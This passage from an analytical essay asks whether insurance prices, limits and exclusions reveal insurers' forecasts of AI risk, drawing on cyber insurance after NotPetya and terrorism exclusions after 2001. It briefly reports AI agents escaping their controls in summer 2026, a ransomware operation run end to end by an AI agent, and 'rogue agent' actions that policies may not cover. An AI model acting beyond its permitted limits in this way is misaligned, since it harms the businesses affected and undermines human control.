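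Testudo's question about the model supplier is more interesting, because an insurer worried about one failure affecting many customers would want to record whose model each customer uses. But Testudo may only want to know which suppliers' models attract the most lawsuits.

CFC, a specialist insurer in London, instead added explicit AI coverage to seven of its existing product lines in June 2026. This may have cost CFC little, since older policies that didn't mention AI probably already covered many of the same losses. An AI clause in a wider policy also has no visible price unless the insurer charges for it separately.

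These products cover such different losses that there is no single price of AI risk. Leung and colleagues found that insurers specialise by type of failure. Munich Re emphasises model performance, Armilla emphasises false output and general AI liability, and the cyber insurer Coalition emphasises fraud that uses faked voices and video. They compared what insurers advertise, and the contracts may cover less.

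### Turning a price into a probability

The rate on line is the premium divided by the limit. A policy that costs $200,000 a year and pays up to $10 million has a rate on line of 2%. (These figures are an illustration, not a real quote.) Suppose the premium is *k* times what the insurer expects to pay out, and every claim uses up the whole limit. The yearly chance of a claim, *p*, is then

*p = rate on line ÷ k*.

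If the insurer charges its expected loss, *k* is 1 and the implied chance is 2%. If it charges five times its expected loss, to cover expenses, capital and uncertainty, the implied chance is 0.4%. The actuaries in Hogarth and Kunreuther's survey charged nearly three times the expected loss when experts disagreed and all the computers could fail together. With that mark-up, the implied chance is about 0.7%.

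| Rate on line | Premium equals expected loss | Three times expected loss | Five times expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.67% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.67% | 1% |

Real claims are often smaller than the limit, which lowers the implied chance of a full-limit loss. Suppose the insurer in the example charges twice its expected loss, so it expects to pay $100,000 a year. If small claims and legal fees account for $80,000 of that, only $20,000 is left for full-limit losses, and their implied chance is 0.2% instead of 1%. So for any given mark-up, the formula gives the highest chance of a full-limit loss that is consistent with the price.

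The formula's main weakness is that *k* could be less than 1. A new insurer may sell below cost for a few years to win customers or collect data. If it charges only half of what it expects to pay, a 2% rate on line is compatible with a 4% chance of a full-limit loss. A managing general agent typically earns commission on each policy, so it has another reason to keep prices low. The insurers behind it pay the claims, so they have a reason to object, but they may need several years of results to see that the price is too low.

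The best available figures on real prices come from The Information, as relayed by PYMNTS. Standalone AI liability policies from Munich Re and startups such as Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. Nobody can calculate a rate on line from these ranges because they don't show which premium buys which limit.

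We can still guess at the rates on line. If $500 buys a $2 million limit and $500,000 buys a $50 million limit, the rates are 0.025% and 1%, both below the 2% in the example. But if the $500,000 policy has a limit of only $10 million, its rate is 5%. The cheapest policies probably go to small firms that could hardly cause $2 million of damage, which may be the only reason their price is so low.

Any probability worked out this way also describes only the customers the insurer accepted. Munich Re evaluates an AI system before insuring it and can turn down a bad one. If a tested camera has a 0.4% chance of causing a large loss, the chance for the average untested camera could easily be higher.

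The probability may also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, a customer that keeps upgrading its agents could give them tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. The insurer has to set the price at the start, before anyone has seen how the upgraded agents behave.

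### Why the price leaves out a shared failure

Suppose an insurer has 200 customers, each with a $10 million limit and a 0.4% chance of a full-limit loss in a year. If all the customers depend on one AI model and have their losses at the same time, the insurer loses $2 billion about once in 250 years, but the expected loss on each policy is the same as if the losses were independent.

A careful insurer would charge more for the shared risk because of the capital it requires, but an insurer that plans only for the worst year in 200 would not, as in the earlier factory example. An outsider who sees a 2% rate on line can't tell which kind of insurer set it.

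Some policies may exclude the shared failure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from the failures of "upstream" AI model providers. An insurer that follows this advice can offer a low price while expecting a catastrophe, because the policy doesn't cover it. Leung and colleagues likewise place the failure of a widely used model outside conventional private insurance. Readers therefore can't treat an AI premium as a forecast without knowing what the policy excludes.

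Insurers may set low limits because they fear having to pay for one failure that hits many customers at once. But a startup with little capital and no claims history would also offer low limits, even if it had no such fear. If insurers raise their limits as they collect claims data, even though most customers still depend on the same few models, lack of experience was probably the larger cause of the low limits.

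### Cover for AI developers

The companies that build AI models can buy very little insurance compared with the claims against them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). A person who knew the policy said the true figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI faced.

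CSIS says that a single Fortune 500 company can buy billions of dollars of cover in established lines such as property and marine cargo. Kalinich told the Financial Times that the industry doesn't yet have "enough capacity" for model providers, meaning the money that insurers are willing to put at risk. Insurers could have several reasons for offering so little.

One reason an insurer might refuse to offer a large limit is that many of the claims already exist. Authors, newspapers and the parents of a teenager who killed himself have sued OpenAI. Those lawsuits could be reason enough to refuse, whatever the insurer thinks about future AI disasters.

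There are also few developers to insure. Suppose an insurer covered five of them for $1 billion each, and each had an independent 2% chance of a full-limit loss each year. The insurer would expect to pay $100 million a year. To hold enough capital for a 1-in-200 year and earn the 10% return used earlier, it would have to charge about $182 million. With 10,000 small independent customers, the same rule added only about 2% to the expected loss. Cover for developers would therefore be expensive even if they were no riskier than other companies and their losses were independent.

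#### Who paid for Anthropic's settlement?

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the largest known test of a developer's insurance. The company agreed to it in September 2025, and a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). CSIS says that Anthropic is paying the settlement from its own funds. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, says only that some of the money would come from those funds. The summary of *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says that insurance "didn't fully pay" for the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it.

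Anthropic could afford the settlement, since it had raised $32 billion from investors by the time of the Semafor report. The case is weak evidence about dangerous AI. Writers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had pirated about half a million books to train its chatbot. People made those copies, and the loss would have been the same if the model had worked perfectly. But the settlement does show that one legal dispute can cost a developer five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover.

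#### Self-insurance

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to cover its own losses. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, so considering one is not a sign of unusual alarm. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", because the parent company still bears the loss. A captive's premiums don't reflect an outsider's forecast of losses, but if it buys reinsurance, the reinsurer's price might.

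Trout and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which the leading developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers know much more about their systems than insurers do, and each would have to help pay for the others' disasters. The amounts they charged each other might therefore be a better forecast of large losses than any price now on the market.

Developers pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a contractor paid $2,400 for a year of access and a chatbot's mistake led to a $400,000 injury claim, the contractor could recover at most $2,400 from OpenAI. If the contractor's insurer paid the claim and sought to recover the money from OpenAI, it would normally face the same cap. OpenAI, Anthropic and other large providers promise to protect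 customers against intellectual property claims, but CSIS notes that these promises don't cover bodily injury, discrimination or defamation. A developer's insurance limit is a poor measure of the harm its models might do, because other companies and their insurers would pay much of the cost.

#### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that no single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The filing also said that insurers may lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage"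 (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

This warning is weaker evidence than it sounds that insurers foresee a catastrophe, because it came from a customer, not an insurer. Companies that sell shares have good legal reasons to list every serious risk, since investors may sue over one they omit. About 94 pages of Anthropic's filing are about risks. The sentence about insurance also concerns how large a loss could be and gives no probability. Someone who thought AI had a one-in-a-million chance of causing damage on the scale of a major war would agree with it.

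The filing is better evidence of what Anthropic believes. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Neither insurance prices nor exclusions can confirm or refute such an estimate.

Sellers also mentions that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. This is an actual price change, but AI may not be the reason. A company about to list its shares will soon have many more shareholders who could sue its leaders, so its premium would probably rise even if it didn't sell AI.

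### Could cyber insurance stay cheap while attacks improve?

Cyber insurance may eventually be a better guide to AI risk than specialist AI policies, because the market is much larger. Coalition puts outstanding cyber limits at close to $1 trillion, Reinsurance News reported in October 2026. Matching that would take 20,000 AI policies at AIUC's maximum of $50 million. An attack that used up 1% of the cyber limits would cost insurers about $10 billion.

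AI has already made attacks faster and cheaper. According to a Gallagher Re analysis that CSIS cites, the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly ten hours in 2026. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig documented the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish after a human picked the target. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, said that ransomware "used to require a team", and that the cost of the team limited which victims were worth attacking. CSIS says nearly every cyber pricing model assumes that sophisticated attacks are expensive. If they become cheap, criminals could target small firms they used to ignore.

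Cyber premiums could stay flat or fall in these conditions even if insurers believe the warnings. Coalition thinks that cyber risk can stay flat for years and then jump once attackers find a profitable way to use a new technology. Like a reinsurer with one-year treaties, a cyber insurer can wait for signs of the jump before it raises its price, although it would already have sold a year's policies at the old price if the jump were sudden. Insurers might also doubt the warnings, because security teams use AI too, and CSIS notes that none of the escapes by AI agents in summer 2026 caused substantial harm.

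But competition could produce the same price. Suppose a cyber policy costs $10,000 a year. The insurer expects to pay $6,000 of that in claims and keeps $4,000 for expenses, capital and profit. Better attacks then raise its expected claims to $7,000, while rivals with spare capital force it to accept $2,500 for everything else. The premium falls by 5% to $9,500, even though the insurer expects to pay a sixth more in claims. Another insurer might cut its price to the same $9,500 because it expects only $5,500 in claims.

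A forecaster could try to separate the two explanations by comparing cyber prices with prices for insurance unrelated to hacking. Reinsurers had plenty of capital in 2026, and many of their largest price cuts were for property, even though AI attacks have little effect on losses from storms and fires. If cyber prices fell about as much as property prices, competition would be the simpler explanation. A much larger fall in cyber prices would suggest that insurers expected fewer or smaller cyber claims. The same comparison would work for technology professional liability and directors' and officers' cover, where general price competition could also hide insurers' growing worry about AI.

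The comparison would also have to allow for changes in coverage. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, says insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies. *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026), an opinion article in Insurance Journal, complains that many cyber insurers either exclude AI completely or don't mention it. CSIS reports that a review of the summer's incidents, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, recommended that they check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover the actions of a rogue agent. If a cyber policy's premium falls 5% but the policy pays for far fewer AI losses, it has in effect become more expensive for a customer worried about AI.

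## What did the exclusion of silent cyber predict?

Insurers removed most silent cyber cover only after a cyberattack had cost them about $3 billion, and only when a British regulator and Lloyd's pressed them to. The regulator had warned of such losses seven months before the attack, when few insurers excluded them. Some insurers and modelling firms later described a much larger event, which has not happened as of December 2026.

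### Early exclusions for viruses and data

Since January 2001, London property insurers have used two clauses, NMA2914 and NMA2915, that exclude damage from computer viruses but still cover a fire or explosion that a virus causes. BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a broker's guide, compares them with later wordings. Also in 2001, ISO revised its American general liability form to specify that "electronic data is not tangible property", according to IRMI's *The 2001 ISO CGL Revision*. Because the policy pays only for damage to tangible property, a business that wiped a customer's files could no longer claim for the lost data. In 2004, ISO added an exclusion for lost or corrupted data and offered a separate form covering almost exactly what the exclusion removed, as IRMI's *The 2004 ISO CGL Policy* explains.

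These clauses followed very expensive viruses such as ILOVEYOU, which caused $15 billion of economic damage in 2000, according to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*. The two most expensive viruses on Verisk's list, Sobig in 2003 and Mydoom in 2004, cost more than $35 billion each. Anyone who read the 2001 clauses as a forecast of more virus damage would therefore have been right. But Verisk found that neither Sobig nor Mydoom caused meaningful losses for insurers, and no cyber event did until 2017.

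In 2014, ISO introduced optional data breach exclusions that closely resemble its AI forms. One removed breaches from both parts of the general liability policy, as CG 40 47 does for AI, and another removed them from Coverage B alone, as CG 40 48 does. Ron Beiderman of ISO explained in Insurance Journal's *ISO Comments on CGL Endorsements for Data Breach Liability Exclusions* (2014) that standalone cyber policies were already on sale. The forms were available in 53 of 54 jurisdictions within weeks, but he couldn't say whether or how insurers were using them. Joe Lam of Verisk said much the same about the AI forms twelve years later.

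### A regulator's warning

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, asked insurers, brokers and modelling firms about cyber risk from October 2015 to June 2016. It reported the results in a letter to chief executives on November 14, 2016. The letter, *Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016), called silent cyber risk "material" and said the potential for a significant loss was growing. It already used the term "silent cyber", although Leung and colleagues date the concept to after the 2017 attack.

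Almost everyone the PRA spoke to acknowledged the danger but had done little about it. Liability, property and reinsurance contracts rarely excluded cyber losses. Aviation underwriters did not exclude them because they thought the risk was "zero or minimal", which the PRA found concerning.

Seven months later, on June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world. The attackers had broken into a Ukrainian software company and hidden the malware in updates to its accounting program, which many foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used. At the drug maker Merck, the malware infected about 10,000 machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023). The American and British governments blamed Russia, which denied it. *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe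 in Cyber Insurance* (Bateman, 2020) cites an estimate of $10 billion in total losses, of which insurers covered about $3 billion.

Verisk estimated in 2019 that about 85% of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on property policies that didn't expressly offer cyber cover, which was the kind of loss the PRA had warned about. NotPetya hit hundreds of organisations at once, and people in insurance often cite it as an example of accumulation, but two companies accounted for more than 80% of the insured loss. Without them, Verisk said, the cost to insurers would have resembled that of a bad hailstorm in a single state.

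In early 2017, few property policies had cyber exclusions, but this was a poor guide to the coming months. Many insurers hadn't worked out what they were covering, so the lack of exclusions didn't show that they had considered the risk and weren't worried. It was very weak evidence about the risk itself.

### How the Merck and Mondelez claims ended

Merck claimed at least $1.3 billion, mostly for business interruption. Its property policies had total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. In August 2018, most of its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Many of them later settled, and the remaining eight disputed about $699 million.

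A trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge noted that both sides knew cyberattacks were becoming more common, yet the insurers "did nothing to change the language". The appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion didn't apply. New Jersey's Supreme Court then took the case, but the parties settled confidentially in January 2024, before it ruled, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

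Merck's policies expressly covered the corruption of computer data, and income lost when a malicious act stopped Merck's computers from working. Some of what the industry calls silent cyber was therefore cover that insurers had put in writing, apparently without considering how much it could cost.

The food company Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya and claimed $100 million. It had no cyber policy, so it claimed under its property policy, and Zurich American refused to pay on similar grounds, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. The two companies settled on October 27, 2022, the day their trial was due to finish, according to *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022). Neither side disclosed the terms.

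These cases gave insurers a reason to write explicit exclusions whatever they thought of future risks. An insurer that relies on an old, general clause can spend five years in court and then hear from a judge that it should have updated its wording. A cautious lawyer at an insurance company could recommend an AI exclusion for this reason alone.

### The order to cover cyber or exclude it

The PRA published its final expectations on July 5, 2017, eight days after NotPetya. It had proposed them the previous November, so the attack didn't prompt them. It surveyed insurers in May 2018. Sweeney (2019), in *Cyber underwriting risk*, reported that insurers' estimates of their silent exposure in lines such as property, marine and aviation ranged anywhere "between zero and the full limits". Some thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major American natural catastrophe. The PRA told firms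 to draw up plans by mid-2019 to reduce their unintended exposure.

On July 4, 2019, Lloyd's went further and announced that every policy would have to state whether it covered cyber losses (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*). The rule applied from January 1, 2020 to policies on customers' own property, and Lloyd's planned to extend it to liability and reinsurance in 2020 and 2021. An insurer could comply by promising to pay for cyber losses, so the rule didn't require exclusions.

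In November 2019, the Lloyd's Market Association published model clauses that insurers could use or change. Two of them, LMA5400 and LMA5401, distinguish a "Cyber Act", which is malicious, from a "Cyber Incident", which is an accident or operating error. Suppose a computer fault overheats a furnace at the ladder firm and the factory burns down. Under LMA5400, the insurer pays for the fire if an employee's programming mistake caused it, but not if a hacker did. Under LMA5401, it pays in neither case. LMA5401 also removes cover for data that an ordinary fire destroys, even if no computer failed.

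The 2001 clauses would have covered the fire even if it began with a malicious virus. BMS warned that businesses could now be uninsured for large fires after cyberattacks, and gave the example of an attack that badly damaged a German steel mill. Insurers using the new clauses were therefore avoiding some rare and very expensive losses. But the new clauses apply regardless of the size of the loss or the number of companies affected, so they also exclude a small fire at one factory.

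In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies, including those that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Craig Dunn of the broker Aon told The Record that most insurers were choosing versions of the exclusion that would still cover something like North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony. Such wording is much closer to what an insurer would write if it feared accumulation, because it excludes an attack on a whole country but still covers an attack on one company.

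Even so, it only roughly matches the event insurers fear. Lloyd's acknowledged in a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings*, that systemic cyber risk doesn't come only from state-backed attacks. Bateman had already criticised insurers for using war as a "crude proxy for catastrophic risk". He proposed a separate exclusion based on the scale and nature of the losses, which could apply even if the cause was an accident.

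### Which came first?

| Step | Date | What came before it | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| London virus clauses and ISO's data wording | 2001 | ILOVEYOU and disputes over lost data | A new kind of claim |
| ISO's data-breach exclusions | May 2014 | Well-publicised breaches, and cyber policies already on sale | Separate cover existed |
| The PRA's warning | November 2016 | No large insured cyber loss | Expectation of a loss |
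| Lloyd's order to cover or exclude cyber | July 2019 | NotPetya and the PRA's demands | Regulation, reinforced by a loss |
| LMA5400 and LMA5401 | November 2019 | Lloyd's order | The order |
| Lloyd's rule on state-backed attacks | August 2022 | NotPetya and Merck's first court victory | Expectation of a larger loss |

Of these steps, the PRA's 2016 letter is the clearest case of foreseeing a large insured loss before one had happened. The PRA is a regulator and doesn't sell insurance, and its letter wasn't an exclusion.

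It is hard to separate the effects of regulation and NotPetya on the 2019 order. The PRA was pressing insurers before the attack and would probably have continued without it, but a $3 billion loss presumably made its demands easier to justify. Insurers told the PRA that market conditions, pressure from brokers and a lack of data had held them back. The order applied to every insurer at Lloyd's, so it would have reduced each insurer's risk of losing customers to a rival there.

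### Did the larger event happen?

The PRA's warning soon came true, but it gave no date or amount, which made it hard to get wrong. The PRA also said that liability insurance could be significantly exposed, whereas NotPetya's cost fell mostly on property insurance.

Forecasts of larger losses have not come true so far. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) modelled disasters that could hit American standalone cyber policies. The most expensive, a widespread loss of data through a leading operating-system provider, would cost insurers up to $23.8 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists similar estimates, including one from the insurer Coalition that American insurers would lose $30 billion in a 1-in-250-year cyber event. Bateman cites a scenario in which malware causes up to $193 billion of losses worldwide, a figure that includes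 uninsured losses.

The best test so far came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Early estimates of the insured loss ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, which is about 2% to 6% of the $23.8 billion scenario and at most half of NotPetya's insured loss. The crash was an accident, so an exclusion for state-backed attacks would not have applied.

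As of December 2026, no insured cyber loss close to $20 billion is on public record. Even the highest estimate for the technology provider's November 2025 outage, mentioned earlier, is below $20 billion.

This absence is weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated. Lloyd's rule took effect almost seven years ago. The chance of seven years without the feared event is about 97% if its yearly chance is 1 in 250, and about 48% if its yearly chance is 1 in 10. Seven years without the event are therefore only about twice as likely under the first estimate as under the second, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 25.

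### The losses that did arrive

The next serious trouble for cyber insurers was ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their prices. Most of these attacks were separate crimes against individual companies. The claims fell largely on cyber policies that insurers had chosen to sell, so excluding cyber from property policies did not protect insurers from them. At most, a forecaster could have inferred from the exclusions that cyber losses in general might increase.

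Trout blames the pandemic, when criminals took advantage of public anxiety and companies moved their staff to remote work before their security was ready. He points out that prices and loss ratios (the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims) later returned to their earlier levels.

The fall in loss ratios is weak evidence about the cause, because higher prices alone lower the ratio. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays $70 million in claims has a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and keeps the same customers and claims, the ratio falls to 35%, whether the pandemic caused the claims or the insurer had underestimated ransomware. The later fall in prices fits Trout's explanation better, but competition between insurers could also have caused it.

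### How much did cyber insurers learn?

If insurers learned to price cyber risk well, their judgement about another new technology deserves more weight. Trout thinks that they did so fairly well overall. The industry's loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya and WannaCry, and he concludes that insurers had successfully allowed for such attacks. (Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC.)

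Trout's evidence from 2017 is weaker than it looks. If 85% of NotPetya's insured loss fell on policies without express cyber cover, cyber policies paid at most about $450 million of the $3 billion. The loss ratio for cyber insurance leaves out the property claims, the ones insurers failed to foresee. He also acknowledges that cyber insurers stayed profitable partly because they excluded or capped catastrophic losses.

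Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which Trout cites, they argue that cyber insurers learned little about the risk they were pricing, and point to the price rises that followed the losses of 2020 and 2021. Trout concedes that a good result across the whole market is weak evidence that insurers can price an individual customer's risk. The insurer of engineering consultancies in the earlier example could collect enough to pay all its claims and still not know which firms checked their drafts.

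The PRA's findings support the sceptics. In 2016, it judged that insurers didn't sufficiently understand how large losses could be on the cyber policies they sold deliberately. It also warned that past claims might be a poor guide because the risk kept changing. By 2019, insurers' own stress tests suggested that one event could cost several times a year's cyber premiums, but their estimates still differed widely. Good loss ratios in ordinary years don't show which estimate was right. Insurers have less claims experience with AI than they had with cyber in 2019, so an AI exclusion probably reflects even less private knowledge about extreme losses.

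### How closely does AI resemble cyber?

When insurers removed silent cyber, their customers could buy cyber insurance instead. By 2014, ISO had offered a cyber form for almost ten years, and in 2016 the PRA described cyber as a key area of growth. After Lloyd's order, London insurers also offered policies to fill the gaps the new exclusions left. A cyber exclusion could therefore move a loss from one policy to another, sometimes at the same insurer.

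Many customers can't buy back the AI coverage that an exclusion removes, so insurers are less likely to be excluding AI mainly to sell that coverage separately. But this doesn't help a forecaster choose between the other explanations, such as fear of large losses and a lack of data.

AI exclusions are also optional. The PRA and Lloyd's required insurers to deal with silent cyber, so an insurer that attached LMA5401 in 2020 may have been choosing the easiest way to comply. No regulator has given insurers a similar order about AI, which makes an AI exclusion somewhat better evidence of what the insurer wants.

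Insurers also moved earlier on AI, filing the first exclusions in 2025 without an AI loss comparable to NotPetya, whereas most of the 2019 cyber clauses followed NotPetya. They may foresee a similar loss from AI, or they may simply have learned from the Merck case that waiting to change policy wording is expensive. An insurer could draw that lesson even if it thought AI was less dangerous than malware.

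AI is harder than cyber to separate from other causes of loss. Leung and colleagues observe that with silent cyber, the question is usually whether a cyber event caused some other loss. With AI, an insurer may also have to decide whether the system caused the harm, was a tool someone used, was itself the faulty product, or was only incidental. Disputes like the one over Merck's war exclusion could therefore be more common, which gives insurers another reason to prefer a broad exclusion.

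The closest precedent for ISO's AI exclusions is probably its 2014 data-breach forms, because they were also optional and applied to the same general liability policy. They would have barely reduced insurers' losses from NotPetya three years later, since those losses fell mainly on property policies. A large AI loss could likewise fall on property or cyber insurance, where ISO's general liability exclusions don't apply.

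## What happened when insurers withdrew from terrorism after 2001?

American insurers began to exclude terrorism only after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had caused what was then the most expensive insured loss in history. The exclusions came too late to predict that loss, and they were a poor guide to the next 25 years, in which no terrorist attack in the United States has cost insurers a comparable amount. Unlike the AI market, though, the terrorism market has prices for the same kind of cover at the same place from before and after insurers became alarmed.

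### Unpriced cover before September 2001

Property policies once covered only the causes of damage they named, such as fire. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) describes how insurers moved over time to policies that covered damage from any cause they did not exclude. These policies did not exclude terrorism, so businesses had silent coverage for it. Insurers thought an attack was too unlikely to justify changing their premiums or reserves.

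Their experience seemed to support this. According to the Federalist Society's *Should the Federal Government Backstop Insurance Industry Terrorism Coverage?*, the 1993 World Trade Center bombing cost insurers $510 million and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing cost them $125 million, while the 1992 Los Angeles riots cost them $775 million. An insurer with those figures had little reason to think terrorism worse than rioting. American insurers continued to cover terrorism without charging for it, despite a warning from Britain, where reinsurers stopped covering terrorism after IRA bombs in the City of London, and insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a state-backed reinsurer, in 1993.

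The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) from the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, writing for the Cato Institute (2005), put the loss at $32.5 billion, and inflation explains most of the difference. The first estimates were around $15 billion, but by February 2002 the usual figure was $50 billion. So for months after the attacks, insurers did not know their losses to within a factor of three.

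Almost no American insurance policies excluded terrorism in August 2001. The lack of exclusions showed only that insurers had not given the risk much thought, as with cyber risk in early 2017.

### Reinsurers left first

Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of the September 11 loss, and they were already short of money after a decade of natural disasters and a fall in the stock market. Many of their contracts with insurers expired at the start of January 2002. They could change the terms without a regulator's permission, so they renewed them without terrorism cover. *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, GAO, reported that little of the reinsurance then on sale covered terrorism.

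Insurers could not exclude terrorism as quickly as reinsurers, because their policies renew throughout the year and regulators said that losing reinsurance was generally no excuse for changing a policy before it expired. Suppose an insurer covers an office tower for $500 million and has passed $450 million of that to reinsurers. If the reinsurance treaty lapses on January 1, the most the insurer could lose to a terrorist attack on the tower rises tenfold, from $50 million to $500 million, although an attack is no more likely. The insurer then has good reason to exclude terrorism as soon as it can, however likely it thinks an attack is.

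In October 2001, ISO asked every state to let insurers exclude terrorism from commercial policies, and it offered the exclusion wording free even to insurers that were not its customers. By February 22, 2002, 45 states had approved. The five that had not were California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, which together made up more than 35% of the commercial market.

ISO's first draft excluded all terrorism losses, however small. Regulators objected, and ISO narrowed the exclusion. The approved version applied only if an attack caused $25 million of damage or 50 serious casualties, but it excluded nuclear, biological and chemical attacks of any size. Incidents within 72 hours of each other counted as one attack if they seemed to be coordinated. The insurer would pay for $200,000 of bomb damage to the ladder firm's factory if the attack caused $20 million of damage in total, but not if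 it caused $30 million.

The lack of a threshold in ISO's AI forms is weak evidence that insurers aren't mainly worried about mass losses. Mass losses were plainly their main worry in October 2001, but ISO still began with a total terrorism exclusion and added a threshold because regulators wanted one.

Many of the regulators GAO interviewed said they approved the exclusion mainly to keep insurers solvent now that reinsurance was no longer available. Their reasons had little to do with the probability of another attack. NAIC officials said that a $25 million loss would threaten the solvency of any one of 886 insurers, about 44% of those selling commercial cover.

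Even then, insurers could not avoid all the risk. Nearly every state required workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees hurt at work, to cover injuries from any cause. About 30 states also required property insurers to pay for fire damage however the fire started, and fire probably did much of the damage at the World Trade Center.

Insurers also had a reason to draw attention to their withdrawal, because they were asking Congress for help. "We do need an insurer of last resort," the chief executive of Chubb told PBS's *Insuring Terror*. Every building that lost its cover strengthened that argument. (Insurers could develop a similar incentive with AI, since CSIS and others propose a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses.) But the fear was more than a bargaining position, because reinsurers gave up business when they left.

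### The price of insuring O'Hare

Chicago's chief financial officer told senators that the city had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of war-and-terrorism liability cover at O'Hare and Midway airports (Knorr 2001, *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*). After the attacks, the insurer cancelled the policy and offered $150 million of cover for $6.95 million. Later accounts often give the new price as $6.9 million and mention only O'Hare.

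The rates on line are

*before: $125,000 ÷ $750 million = 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000*

*after: $6.95 million ÷ $150 million = 4.6%, or about 1 in 22*.

The price of a dollar of cover rose about 278-fold. That somewhat exaggerates the change, because the two policies were different sizes. A claim is more likely to use up the first $150 million of a policy than the last, so the first $150 million should cost more per dollar of cover. At the extreme, if the entire old premium of $125,000 had paid for the first $150 million, the old rate would have been $1 per $1,200 of cover, and the increase would have been about 56-fold. The increase for the same cover was therefore between 56-fold and 278-fold.

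The insurer could have quoted the new premium without changing its estimate of the probability of a claim. If the premium had covered only expected loss, the insurer must have thought there was a 1-in-22 chance each year of a claim that used up the whole limit. But if it still put the chance at 1 in 6,000, the expected loss on $150 million would be $25,000, leaving $6.925 million of the premium. At the 10% return used earlier, that would cover the return on about $69 million of capital, which is less than half the policy's limit. An insurer might well decide to hold that much after seeing a single morning produce claims on property, liability, life and workers' compensation policies.

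Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan report that after the attacks, many insurers focused on how much they could lose in one place and did not weight those losses by how likely an attack was.

The price of other insurance gives some idea of how scarce capital had become. GAO found that one East Coast developer paid $1 million in 2001 for a policy that covered each of its buildings for up to $300 million. For the following year, a policy with the same limit that excluded terrorism cost $5 million. The price rose this much even though fires and storms had not become five times as likely. Premiums had already been rising before September, and insurers then lost a great deal of capital at once.

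The increase can be divided very roughly. Scarce capital might account for a factor of 5, based on the developer's quote. Ambiguity and shared losses might account for another factor of 2.4, based on the survey in which actuaries' expected loss fell from 85% to 36% of the price. Together these make a 12-fold increase. That leaves a factor of about 5 to 23 for a higher estimate of the probability, any further effect of scarce capital, and whatever the insurer could add because Chicago had few other offers. This is only a guess, because the first factor comes from a single company and the second from a questionnaire about computer warranties. But it seems likely that the insurer's estimate of the probability rose several-fold, which was reasonable after September 11, and very unlikely that it rose 278-fold.

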